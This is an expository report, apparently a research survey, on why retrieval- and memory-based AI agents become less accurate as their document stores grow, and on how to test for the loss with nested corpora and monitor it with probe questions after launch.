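*REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software repair. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed the bug in 74 of 297 runs. With a short record of a related earlier repair, it succeeded in 20 runs that had failed (a Gain of 9 percent) and failed in 12 that had succeeded (a Regression of 16 percent). The success rate still rose from 24.9 to 27.6 percent because most runs had failed without memory, but the increase is small enough to be due to chance.

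They also tried the method on other models. The three models that solved at most 31.3 percent of tasks unaided gained 1 to 4 points from the short record. The two that solved more than 47 percent did worse with every form of memory; one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 47.5 to 39.4 percent. They ran most of these tests only once, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

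Memory can still help a highly capable agent, however. Lee, Choi and colleagues' agent averaged 79.5 percent without memory in tests on simulated household chores, science experiments, Minecraft crafting, everyday apps and retail customer service. Three existing memory methods raised the average only to between 80.3 and 81.7 percent. The team's own system, WikiTrace, which lets the agent check each lesson against the record of the task it came from, raised it to 90.2 percent.

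Some regressions happen by chance. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7 percent of the tasks it usually solved. WikiTrace's Regression was lower, at 4.5 percent, while the existing methods did no better than the rerun. The researchers then studied 355 failures on tasks the agent had solved every time without memory. A second model attributed 52 percent of these failures to the agent following a stored lesson, most often because the lesson was wrong.

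Memory helps most when it holds something the agent cannot find elsewhere. A personal assistant without memory has no way to know the user's library number, so b is close to zero and almost nothing can regress. In Xu and colleagues' test of stored notes, the final tasks referred back to earlier ones. Agents without memory succeeded in only 3 to 10 percent of these final tasks, and even agents with badly outdated memory did better.

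### Whether the benefit lasts as memory grows

The software-repair and WikiTrace tests used fixed memories, so they do not show what happens as a store grows. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Live-Evo*, tested a growing memory on 500 forecasting questions over ten weeks. Memory improved the Brier score, which measures the squared error of probability forecasts, by 20.8 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and by 3.0 to 4.5 percent for three other models. The benefit did not grow steadily, and in the last two weeks GPT-4.1 mini's scores with and without memory differed by at most 0.01. Live-Evo gives less weight to entries that made forecasts worse, so its results are weak evidence about memories that only accumulate.

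*MemGuard* (2026) also reports that agents with memory gradually pulled ahead of agents without it as a single store grew over a series of tasks. But it uses cumulative averages, so early successes could hide a later decline.

Agents also got worse in other long runs. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes research in which a model continually consolidated an agent's memory. The memory helped at first, but later the agent did worse than with no memory. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) describes a similar result and adds that the same agent's performance stayed steady when its memory was frozen. The two papers probably refer to the same experiments, so they should not count as separate evidence. In *Let Them Sleep* (2026), the accuracy of an agent that kept every entry fell from about 70 to 58 percent as conversations ran past 100 turns. The agent also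 stored failed approaches and later tried them again.

### Size or relations among entries

At the sizes tested, failures in memories that keep their entries intact are better explained by how the entries relate to one another than by the memory's size. In AgingBench's 200-session runs, GPT-6 Luna still correctly answered 96 to 100 percent of questions about details that never changed, even when other details had gone through 30 versions. With BM25, adding eight unrelated travel memories lowered the score by 2 points, while adding eight conflicting ones lowered it by 50.

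Both readings are partly true, because the expected number of entries that outrank the correct one is the sum of each entry's chance of doing so. Suppose an unrelated entry has a one in 10,000 chance and an entry about the same preference has a one in two chance. Ten entries about the same preference then do as much harm as 50,000 unrelated ones. Unrelated entries would barely affect a test with 135 memories, but they might affect a store shared by a whole company. Dense retrieval lost 18 points from eight unrelated entries, so the chance is much higher than one in 10,000 for some retrievers.

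Size does more direct harm when an agent rewrites its memory to fit a limited space. The consolidating memory lost 97 percent of its facts, although the user never changed any of them. Even then, relations among entries add to the loss. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent that merged its lessons from 15 science tasks into one store did worse than one that kept separate lessons for each task. The merged store accumulated overgeneralised lessons about five times as fast and useless ones about 20 times as fast. Rewriting had removed the conditions under which lessons applied, so those from one task seemed relevant to others.

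Specific relations between entries, such as two different values for the same preference, make an agent less reliable. A general measure of how similar the entries are may miss these relations, and *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* reports that such a measure failed to predict decline. In ordinary use, harmful relations increase as the store grows, because people keep returning to the same budget, diet and colleagues. But an agent with 500 notes on 500 subjects may well be more reliable than one with 50 notes on the same three.

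## Why the loss goes unnoticed between pilot and production

A retriever returns its k highest-ranked chunks even when none of them answers the question. If k is five and the current refund policy has dropped to twelfth place, the agent gets five other passages about refunds, in the same format as before, with no sign that anything is missing.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, measured what agents do in that position. They took 557 questions that BM25 could answer from 21 million Wikipedia passages, removed every passage that held the answer, and asked the questions again. The search tool still returned a full list of passages. The table gives the outcomes in percent for the 257 questions from Natural Questions.

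| Agent | Abstained | Wrong answer | Right answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2 | 79.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4 | 69.6 | 5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 | 50.6 | 14.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4 | 52.9 | 41.6 |

The remaining runs ended without an answer. The scoring matched strings and rejected some good answers, so the wrong-answer column is an upper limit. Across the agents, 65 percent of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage that the search returned. A user who followed a citation to that passage would find a real document containing the same words as the answer.

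The researchers then replaced the passages with a short message saying that the search had found nothing reliable. Averaged over both question sets, the abstention rate for the two Qwen models and Haiku rose from 24 to 84 percent, so these models could abstain but had lacked a signal to do so. The rate for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 percent, because they answered from memory. They might behave differently on a private archive, where they could not answer from memory.

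In that test, the software could identify which questions had lost their answers. A real search tool can only estimate this, and its scores are a poor guide. A detector built on BM25 scores, set to raise few false alarms, caught 16 percent of the unanswerable Natural Questions items and 37 percent of those from a second benchmark. In exact dense retrieval, adding documents to a store can raise the top five similarity scores but never lower them, because a new document enters the top five only by outscoring one already there.

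### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, although the two recall values match those from the Wyoming archive at 54 and 1,128 documents. Suppose each question has one gold document. When the reader gets that document, it answers correctly 90 percent of the time and never abstains. When it doesn't get the document, it abstains 20 percent of the time and answers incorrectly the rest of the time.

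| Outcome | Recall 0.975 | Recall 0.750 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 88% | 68% |
| Abstention | 0.5% | 5% |
| Silent error with the document | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| Silent error without the document | 2% | 20% |
| All silent errors | 12% | 28% |

Correct answers fall by 20 points, but abstentions rise by less than five. Most of the loss turns into silent errors. If c is the reader's accuracy when it has the document and a is the share of misses on which it abstains, then

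rise in silent errors = fall in recall × (c − a)

Here that is 22.5 × 0.7, or about 16 points. If *a* were 95 percent, silent errors would fall slightly, from 9.9 to 8.8 percent, while abstentions would rise from 2 to 24 percent. Users would complain that the agent had stopped answering, and someone would investigate.

Unnecessary abstentions can also hide the change. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 abstained in 25.9 percent of cases where it had enough information. If the reader in the example abstains on the 10 percent of found documents that it would otherwise misread, abstentions rise from 10 to 12.5 percent as recall falls. That increase looks like noise, while silent errors rise from 2 to 20 percent.

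### Whether a reader notices the gap

How often a model makes unsupported claims when its reference material has gaps can depend on its instructions. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim for 71 percent of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90 percent. Adding one sentence that told the model to use only the material and admit any gaps cut these rates to zero and 6 percent. The remaining errors were harder to spot, such as changing "most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5". The pilot study had only 30 cases, all written by one person.

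Whether a model abstains also depends on what text replaces the missing document. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model told to answer only from its context abstained in all 147 runs when given three true but off-topic passages. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models that were explicitly told to abstain if the context was insufficient. When the answer was missing, they answered at most 3 percent of questions. When one of the five passages supported a wrong answer, they answered 41.6 percent on average, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 74.3 percent on one benchmark. Asking the models to reason about sufficiency first lowered the average only to 37.8 percent. Setiawan points out that the instruction makes a model check whether it has enough evidence, which a fluent wrong passage appears to provide.

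A growing store probably lowers a, the rate at which the reader abstains after a miss, because a reader that abstained when it saw only parking memos may well answer when it sees last year's refund policy. If a fell from 95 to 20 percent as recall fell in the worked example, silent errors would rise from 10 to 28 percent, while abstentions would rise only from 2 to 5 percent. An operator who saw the agent abstain sensibly in the pilot would be misled about its later behavior.

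### Agents that keep searching

An agent that can search again may recover a document it missed. In *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026), the agent missed the gold document in the first round but found it later for 18 of 120 questions. But if further searches still miss the document, they tend to make the agent less likely to abstain.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested 27 models using a Minecraft wiki frozen at March 2025 and 300 questions about features documented later. Compared with no search, a single search made the models significantly more likely to acknowledge that the wiki didn't cover the feature in 38 of 40 combinations of model and thinking setting. Letting them request up to two more rounds of search made them significantly less likely to acknowledge this in 30 of the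 40. With the extra rounds, they acknowledged it 46.4 percent of the time on average, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5 to 69.3 percent. Neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at abstaining.

One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The right answer is four, but the frozen wiki predates the item. Qwen3 32B's answer was that no such item existed and that it would therefore provide zero points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and do not count it as abstention. A player holding the armour would notice the error, but a second AI agent given the zero as input might not.

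*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with questions that have no answer anywhere, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. As the search limit rose from zero to 19, o4-mini's accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but it kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. Only 13 to 22 percent of the documents retrieved for the unanswerable questions contained any hint that no answer existed. Company archives probably have the same bias, since few people write a document to say that no policy exists.

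In *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026), giving ten frontier models a search tool overturned 20 to 67 percent of their correct refusals and corrected only 4 to 17 percent of their failures. That test compared search with no search, so it is weaker evidence about repeated searching. The file-searching agent that Wang and colleagues tested also gave unsupported answers more often than single-pass readers, but their test had only 20 unanswerable questions.

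The loss may go unnoticed partly because extra searches often return documents the agent has already retrieved. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes a run in which twelve rounds of search returned 60 results but only 28 different documents. When the agent found no gold passage, it improvised a plausible answer from whatever it had.

The evidence is mixed. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), an agent answered none of five unanswerable questions, while a dense retrieval system answered four. But the agent had the most ungrounded failures overall, on 21 of 51 questions. Refusal rates also vary with the search tool. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. Agents with a conventional mix of lexical and dense search refused 77 percent of the time, and agents with strict keyword conditions refused 83 percent. The paper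 attributes the difference to strict searches failing visibly.

### What operators and users can see

Uptime and error counts record whether the search service and the model responded, which they do even when the search misses the relevant document. Token use doesn't reveal the loss in a single-pass system either. Wang and colleagues found that BM25 used about 5,800 tokens per question, with little change across corpus sizes, even as its accuracy fell.

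The loss is easier to see in an agent that searches repeatedly. The file-searching agent used 226,000 tokens per question on the smallest corpus and 343,000 at 21,614 documents. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), when agents disagreed about a question, the correct ones had made 14 fewer search calls on average. But harder questions could also raise the bill, and a finance team may treat the increase purely as a spending problem.

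Automated quality scores can miss the loss or even reward it. An answer taken from last year's policy gets a good faithfulness score because the retrieved text supports it. Mohammadi found that RAGAS, a widely used scoring tool, also marked down correct abstentions because it treated "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. Scores also depend on the grading model. Claude Haiku 4.5, grading its own answers under the strict instruction, found added claims in 2 percent of the covered parts, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17 percent of the same parts.

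Another common check is to ask the same question several times and treat agreement as confidence. In one test from *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026), a system was asked to name the pharaoh honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an Egyptian monument. It answered Ramesses II all five times, but the right answer was Seti I. Each attempt had started from the same wrong evidence. Across six sets of questions, all five attempts agreed in 59 percent of dense retrieval's errors. Julka also tried accepting an answer only when separate checks on the answers, the evidence and the retrieval all indicated low risk. The accepted answers were 91.9 percent correct, compared with 69.7 percent overall, but the rule accepted only 7.7 percent of answers.

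There is also no normal abstention rate to compare against. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, three commercial products were each 97 to 98 percent accurate when they answered, but their abstention rates ranged from 0.2 to 11.1 percent.

The remaining people who could notice the errors are the users. Staff who test a pilot often know the documents and can recognise a wrong refund limit, but a customer who asks for the limit usually doesn't know it. In the worked example, if users noticed and reported one silent error in ten, an agent that handles 200 questions a week would receive about two complaints a week before the store grew and five or six afterwards. If the number of users had also doubled, the increase would look unremarkable.

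### From a wrong answer to a wrong record

An agent that acts on what it retrieves can turn a ranking error into a lasting one. In the earlier refund case, the current limit is $500 and last year's was $400. The search misses the current policy and returns the old one. The agent e-mails the customer that the limit is $400, issues a $400 refund and enters the amount in the customer's record. It then saves the note "business-class refund limit is $400" for next time. Every tool call succeeds, and the e-mail, the payment and the record all match.

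If the company indexes its e-mail and customer records, the store now holds three new items with the wrong limit, all more recent than the current policy. The next search about refunds can then return more wrong results, and a reader that gives the most weight to the newest source will favor them. Deleting last year's policy no longer fixes the problem, because the copies remain. In the travel-planning test by Ding and colleagues, two repeats of an outdated preference were enough to do serious damage, so a few copies could matter here.

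The amount of contamination depends on the silent error rate. If the agent in the worked example saves a note on each of 1,000 answers a week, it adds about 118 wrong notes a week at the higher recall and 275 at the lower. Abstaining adds no false value, but agents are unlikely to do it often, given that they rarely abstained in AgingBench as competing facts built up.

Errors can also spread within a single task. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic retrieval, describes systems in which each search depends on intermediate results, so a wrong value found early affects later queries.

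This account of write-back combines results from separate experiments. None of the corpus-growth tests let an agent add its own answers to the store and measured the effect, so how fast such errors build up is unknown.

### Documented cases from production

There is much less evidence from live systems than from experiments. In Wu's study of a personal assistant in daily use, failures went unnoticed for days, though they mostly came from faults in the software around the model. The Wyoming archive and chatbot are real, but the archive's growth was simulated.

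InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), a report on a webinar about running agentic systems, lists silent failures and embedding drift among the panellists' concerns. Practitioners' concerns are a reason to look for the loss, but they don't show how common or how large it is.

None of these cases tests one deployed agent on the same questions before and after its store grew. Wang and colleagues tested BM25 on the same 500 questions at nine corpus sizes. To produce similar evidence, a company would need a copy of the old store and a set of questions with known answers, and it would then have to publish an unflattering result. Operators also can't report a loss they don't notice, so the shortage of public cases is weak evidence about how often the loss occurs.

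## Testing on a corpus of production size

An agent usually performs better on a pilot corpus than it will on the full store. The pilot corpus is small and hand-picked, so it tends to lack outdated and misfiled documents. Testers also often write their questions from the documents they have just loaded, so every question has an answer in the store and may share wording with that answer, which makes it easier for the search to find.

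Julka measured the effect of corpus size alone with 143 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions often need facts from two Wikipedia articles. The search for each question first covered its gold passage and nine random passages, then larger sets, up to the full corpus of 2,489 passages. The questions and the embedding model stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of questions whose gold passage appeared in the top results.

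| Candidate passages | Ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 92 | 100 |
| 100 | 56 | 69 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 56 | 61 |
| 2,489 | 27 | 49 | 55 |

With ten candidates, a list of ten results must include the gold passage, so the perfect score in the first row was guaranteed. A pilot with a few dozen chunks and a large k has nearly the same problem. The figures are rough because Julka counted a passage as gold if it contained the answer text, whether or not it answered the question. The test covered only retrieval.

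A pilot also cannot reliably show which system will do best on the full store. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap for Dense Phrase Retrieval*, tested retrievers on small random parts of Wikipedia with the gold passages added. Higher accuracy on these small corpora did not necessarily mean higher accuracy on the full index.

The source of the background documents can also affect which retrieval method performs best in a test. Jones, Turpin and colleagues (2014), in *Size and Source Matter*, divided news and government archives by source and gave every part the same relevant documents. They compared 16 ranking formulas on each part. When one formula was significantly better than another on one part, they checked whether a second part showed the same result. Average agreement ranged from 8 to 74 percent depending on the source, with a median of 62 percent.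 Random mixtures of equal size agreed much more often. The formulas were all older lexical methods, so the figures may not apply to a choice between lexical and dense retrieval. Still, a pilot on wiki pages could well favour a different retriever from the one that works best on chat and e-mail.

### Running a nested-corpus test

A company can test its own agent with the following procedure, which adapts the nested design of Wang and colleagues' experiment and adds to it.

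1. Collect questions with known answers and identify the gold documents for each. Use real users' questions where possible, and include some that the store cannot answer.
2. Search the full store for hard distractors, such as documents on the same subject with the wrong version, date or decision. Check that none of them answers the question.
3. Build the smallest corpus from the gold documents and the hard distractors.
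4. Put all the remaining documents in one random order, stratified by source. If half the archive is chat, then about half of every addition should be chat.
5. Choose sizes that grow by a constant factor, ending with the full production store. Make each corpus by adding documents from the front of the fixed order.
6. At each size, rebuild the index with production settings and run every question with the same model versions, prompts, k and time limits.
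7. Score all the answers with the same judge. Report accuracy, recall, abstentions and silent errors at each size, with confidence intervals.

Wang and colleagues took candidate distractors from BM25's top ten results and from a dense model that reordered a longer BM25 list. A language model then kept the ones that met their criteria. They later ran a dense search over the whole archive for 90 questions. It recovered only 57 of 431 confirmed distractors, but it identified 115 traps and 100 lures. A company should therefore search for distractors with every type of retriever it is considering, because otherwise the test may be hardest for whichever retriever supplied them.

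Every corpus contains the hard distractors, so the test cannot measure the effect of accumulating new versions of the same documents. A company whose policies change often can measure this effect in a second series, keeping the background fixed and adding old versions in steps.

The single fixed order removes one source of noise. If each corpus were a fresh random sample, some of the difference between two scores would come from which documents each contained. Results at the intermediate sizes still depend somewhat on the order, but repeating those sizes with several random selections, as in the Wyoming experiment, reduces this dependence.

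The test also has to use the actual agent, including its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and controls its search loop. Wang and colleagues ran three harnesses with the same model and files. On the smallest corpus, the harnesses scored 86.3, 82.3 and 43.9. Switching harnesses for convenience could therefore change the score by more than the growth of the store would.

### How many questions are enough

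Wang and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals with a bootstrap. They drew 500 questions at random from their set of 500, allowing repeats, and averaged the scores. They did this 10,000 times and reported the range that held the middle 95 percent of the averages. With 100 questions instead of 500, the margin on the smallest corpus would grow from about 3.5 points to about 8, nearly as large as BM25's loss from a tenfold increase in documents.

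Comparing an agent's answers to the same questions at two corpus sizes measures a loss in accuracy more precisely than comparing two separate averages. Suppose an agent answers 75 of 100 questions correctly on the small corpus and 66 on the large one. If the two runs used unrelated sets of questions, the 9-point loss would have a margin of error of about 13 points and could easily be due to chance. If they used the same questions, and 12 answers went from right to wrong while 3 went from wrong to right, the margin would be about 7 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

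Wang and colleagues ran each system once per question, so these intervals cover only the variation from the choice of questions, not the variation between repeated runs. An agent that searches in several steps may take a different path each time, so it probably needs more than one run per question.

### A wrong choice and a wrong forecast

The file-searching agent's results show that a small test can mislead a buyer. On 1,144 documents, the agent narrowly beat BM25, but their intervals overlapped (73.9 to 80.8 for the agent and 71.4 to 77.9 for BM25), so a careful tester would have called the result a tie. On the full archive of 511,959 documents, the agent was about 20 points behind BM25, a gap the small test gave no sign of.

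A tester who knows that accuracy falls with size might try to forecast the final score from two smaller tests. Since many scores fall by similar amounts with each tenfold increase, the obvious method is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

forecast = score at the larger test size − loss per tenfold × log₁₀(full size / larger test size)

The agent scored 50.9 on 131,876 documents, after losing 12.9 points per tenfold increase in size from the smallest corpus. The full archive is 3.9 times as large, which is 0.59 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. At the same rate of loss, the agent would score 50.9 − 12.9 × 0.59, or about 43, on the full archive, but it scored 30.7.

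| System | Forecast from 1,144 and 6,980 documents | Forecast from 1,144 and 131,876 documents | Measured at 511,959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 59.2 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| Dense retrieval | 34.1 | 29.7 | 29.9 |
| File-searching agent | 52.1 | 43.3 | 30.7 |

The longer test predicted the results of both single-search systems to within a point, but it underestimated the agent's losses, which grew more steeply beyond the tested sizes. One warning sign was that the agent ran out of model calls more often at 131,876 documents than on smaller corpora. When more runs hit a limit as the corpus grows, a tester should not expect losses to keep following a straight line.

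The forecasts from the two small corpora were too high for all three systems, partly because extrapolating from so few documents magnifies sampling error. The full archive is 73 times larger than 6,980 documents, so a one-point error in the score at that smaller size moves the forecast by 3.4 points. Testing at full size avoids this problem, at least until the store grows beyond the tested size.

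### A synthetic company archive

A company may not yet have a large archive to test on, or may want to test on one larger than its own. Outside researchers have more trouble getting one, because real archives are confidential. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* provides a substitute archive of about 500,000 documents from an invented AI company, Redwood Inference. Most of the benchmark's developers work at Onyx, an AI software company.

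The developers began by writing a company overview, a list of major initiatives, an employee directory, a folder structure and formatting rules, with help from a language model. They then used the model to generate the documents in two ways. For core projects of around 100 documents each, they gave it access to other documents from the same project, so that tickets, meetings and decisions refer to one another. For the rest of the archive, they gave it only general company information and the names of files on the same narrow topic. This guidance was needed to keep the documents varied. When they requested 100 documents with only the company overview as context, a judge model classified over 40 percent as having a very close match.

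The developers then added misfiled documents, near-copies with altered facts and informal files such as memes.

The 500 questions cover ten types. The largest group, with 175, is simple lookups, and another 125 describe the answer indirectly, using few of the source's words. Others require every relevant document or involve documents that conflict. In the developers' own tests, BM25 answered 79 percent of the simple lookups correctly but only 45 percent of the indirect questions. Dense retrieval, which should handle rewording better, answered 50 and 33 percent correctly. An agent's overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions, so a company should test with a mix that matches what its users ask.

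Some groups are too small to support firm conclusions. All three of the developers' systems correctly declined all 20 questions that had no answer in the archive, but a system that fails on one such question in ten would still have a 12 percent chance of declining all 20.

### How realistic the archive is

The developers compared their archive with a sample of Onyx's own data and with the web pages in BrowseComp-Plus. They measured the similarity of document embeddings, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

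| Documents compared | Synthetic archive | Onyx's data | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document and its ten nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Two documents in the same topic cluster | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Two documents in different clusters | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The match on nearest neighbours is encouraging, since those are the documents most likely to outrank the right one. It also suggests that a test on web pages will underestimate the competition inside a company archive. But the synthetic documents are more alike overall than the real ones. The developers attribute this to a shortage of realistic off-topic material. In a real archive, such material adds to the document count without making retrieval much harder, so they argue that the synthetic archive behaves like a larger one. If so, the loss measured on it for each tenfold increase in documents may not apply to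 a real company. The comparison also covers only one real company, which is in the same industry as the invented one.

Chat threads written by a language model also lack the tangents and misunderstandings of real ones. The documents are flattened text, with no embedded tables or images, and invented values can follow recognisable patterns, such as the timestamp 123456789. Some of these differences make retrieval easier and others make it harder, so the net effect is unknown. A synthetic archive is better suited to comparing designs than to predicting the accuracy of a particular company's agent. The developers have released their software, so a company can generate an archive closer to its own industry and mix of documents.

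### Testing for faults other than size

*LayerRAG-Bench* has only 160 documents, so it cannot measure the effect of growth. It tests whether an agent handles specific faults that a large store is likely to have. The agent answers questions posed in three ways about each of 80 invented company policies. The benchmark introduces one fault at a time, for example by removing the current policy from the index or supplying text from the wrong session. The table gives results for nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 2,160 runs per condition.

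| Condition | Correct | Wrong but supported by retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 90.6% | 1.2% |
| Conflicting documents | 90.4% | 1.2% |
| Current policy missing from the index | 0% | 0.7% |
| Text from the wrong session | 0% | 77.6% |
| Tool returns nothing | 0% | 0% |

An agent without access to the answer can only score zero, so the last column is more informative. With text from the wrong session, most runs ended in a silent error, such as a limit of 30 days instead of the correct 45. Outdated evidence produced only 15 such answers out of 2,160, although the paper's abstract says it produced many.

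The benchmark's main score treats every abstention as a failure, so it may not reflect improvements in safety. In a smaller study with one model and eight tasks, the author added controls that checked the evidence before the agent answered. Correct answers barely changed, going from 25 of 72 to 24, but safe outcomes, which include abstaining when the evidence is unusable, rose from 36 to 72.

A clean test corpus can also favour a fragile design. A search filtered by each document's department label ranked the required document first for 95 percent of questions when the labels were accurate, but for none when they were corrupted. A plain word search ranked it first for 53 percent in both cases.

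The policies are short and follow templates, and the prompts for the model runs included a metadata field that stated the answer given in each document. Reading was therefore easier than it would be in practice. A company could use the same faults in its own test, introducing them at several sizes of a nested corpus to see whether they do more harm as the store grows.

### When the full corpus is too expensive to test

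Indexing a large corpus can take too long to repeat for every design. Fröbe, Parry and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate in *Corpus Subsampling* that indexing half of ClueWeb09, a collection of about a billion web pages, would take 71 days on one graphics processor. They looked for a way to pick a small part of a corpus that gives nearly the same score as the whole.

A common shortcut is to keep the relevant documents and fill the rest of the sample with random ones. This makes the test far too easy, because random documents rarely rank close to relevant ones. Only about one ClueWeb09 page in 100,000 ranked high enough in any submitted search for assessors to judge it, so a random page would almost never compete for a top position. On MS MARCO, a 1,000-document sample made this way inflated nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.528 on average.

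Fröbe and colleagues instead pooled the top results of many retrieval systems from earlier evaluations. The pool contains the documents that real systems had trouble distinguishing from the right ones. To check that this would be fair to a new system, they left out one research group's systems at a time, built the sample from the other groups' results, and estimated the scores of the systems they had left out. The table shows the typical error in nDCG@10 on ClueWeb09, assuming that assessors judge every document the new system retrieves.

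| How the sample was made | Documents | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents plus random ones | 10,000 | 0.386 |
| BM25's top 1,000 for each query | 48,091 | 0.083 |
| Top 100 from every system | 77,013 | 0.030 |
| Top 1,000 from every system | 629,140 | 0.023 |

Few companies have dozens of systems to pool. Kim and colleagues propose a simpler version, which takes one existing retriever's top passages for all the test questions and adds the gold passages. The weaker result for BM25 alone suggests that combining several different retrievers is safer.

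Pooled samples are good for comparing average scores near the top of the ranking, but they may not preserve the results for individual questions and can miss losses further down. Caspari and colleagues used a similar method to choose the distractors they kept at every corpus size. Even with those distractors included, adding random passages to grow the corpus from 10,000 to 100 million lowered recall at 100 by 29 points for the model that did best at full scale. An agent that reads far down the results should therefore be tested on a larger corpus.

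A sample also will not reveal problems caused by the number of files. The file-searching agent ran out of calls because it had so many places to look, and a sample with a hundredth of the documents would remove most of those places. A company can use a pooled sample to narrow its options, but it should test the final candidate on the full store.

### Right answers that count as wrong

A test usually counts retrieval as successful if the results include a gold document, meaning one labelled as answering the question. Nobody can read every document in a large corpus, so some that answer the question have no label. Testers call these documents unjudged, and a retriever usually gets no credit for returning one.

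Unjudged documents can substantially lower a retriever's measured score. Webis' *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (2023) gives the example of ANCE, a dense retriever, on a collection of COVID-19 research. Assessors had not judged 22.4 percent of its top ten results. After they judged them, its nDCG@10 rose from 0.652 to 0.735.

The problem gets worse as retrievers improve. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) tested four retrievers on 858 questions from conversations. When the top five results included no gold document, a language model judged whether they contained the answer anyway.

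| Retriever's nDCG@10 | No gold document in the top 5 | Share of those that contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 72% | 28% |
| 0.44 | 35% | 45% |
| 0.55 | 23% | 68% |
| 0.59 | 18% | 72% |

The best retriever found a gold document for 82 percent of questions. It found usable evidence for about 95 percent if the unlabelled answers are also counted.

One question was why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The retriever returned a document explaining that the meter relies on an enzyme specific to glucose. The gold document contained the same passage, but the retriever had not returned that copy, so the evidence was labeled as missing. An agent would therefore have been marked wrong for answering correctly and right for abstaining.

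A lenient judge model could have exaggerated the effect, so Kochergin and Konovalov checked it in several ways. A small reader model answered 62 to 67 percent of these questions correctly from the supposedly inadequate results, compared with 1 percent when it had no documents. Estimates of how common the problem was varied across other judge models, but all of them showed it growing with better retrievers. On a second benchmark, where people had labelled the documents, the effect was in the same direction but smaller.

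In a nested-corpus test, unlabelled answers can exaggerate the loss from growth. Suppose recall falls from 90 to 70 percent as the corpus grows, but in three in ten of the misses on the large corpus, the agent retrieved an unlabelled document that contains the answer. The agent then has the evidence for 79 percent of questions, so the true loss is 11 points rather than 20. Scoring the final answers against a reference answer avoids some of this error, but the tester still needs correct labels to tell retrieval failures from reading failures.

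Hard distractors need particular attention because a search for documents that closely resemble the right one will find some that are also right. For one of the stronger retrievers, 41 percent of the unlabelled answers came from documents that the benchmark's developers had collected as wrong answers to the same question.

The usual remedy is to judge the unlabelled documents that the tested systems retrieve. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* pooled results from BM25, dense retrieval and a file-searching agent. Three language-model judges rated each document as required, relevant but unnecessary, or irrelevant, and a new document needed a majority of their votes to be added to the gold set. A company can do the same and have staff check a sample of the verdicts. If a newly found answer was among the background documents, the tester should move it to the smallest corpus and rerun the test. Otherwise the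 larger corpora would contain answers that the smaller ones lack, and the test would no longer isolate the effect of size.

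## Monitoring a deployed agent as its store grows

A test before launch covers the store only up to its size at that time. To track accuracy after launch, an operator can ask the live agent questions with known answers, grade samples of its real answers, or monitor signals that need no grading. These signals are easy to collect but predict errors poorly, so most of the useful evidence comes from known answers and human grades.

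### Probe questions

A probe question is a question with a known answer that the operator periodically asks the deployed agent under production settings. The questions from a nested-corpus test can serve as the first set. Each probe needs an answer key and a list of its gold documents, and the agent's answer is marked right or wrong on each run. If the answers are names, dates or amounts, a program can mark them, as in AgingBench, the memory benchmark from *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, which avoids the grading errors discussed below.

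Suppose an operator runs 280 probes at launch and again a year later. Accuracy falls from 85 to 80 percent.

| | Right a year later | Wrong a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Right at launch | 218 | 20 |
| Wrong at launch | 6 | 36 |

McNemar's test, a standard method from 1947, ignores the 254 probes whose marks stayed the same. If the agent had not become worse, each of the other 26 would have been equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. With b probes turning wrong and c turning right, the chance of a result at least this bad is

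p = [C(b+c, b) + C(b+c, b+1) + … + C(b+c, b+c)] / 2^(b+c)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With b = 20 and c = 6, p is about 0.5 percent, so the fall is very unlikely to be chance.

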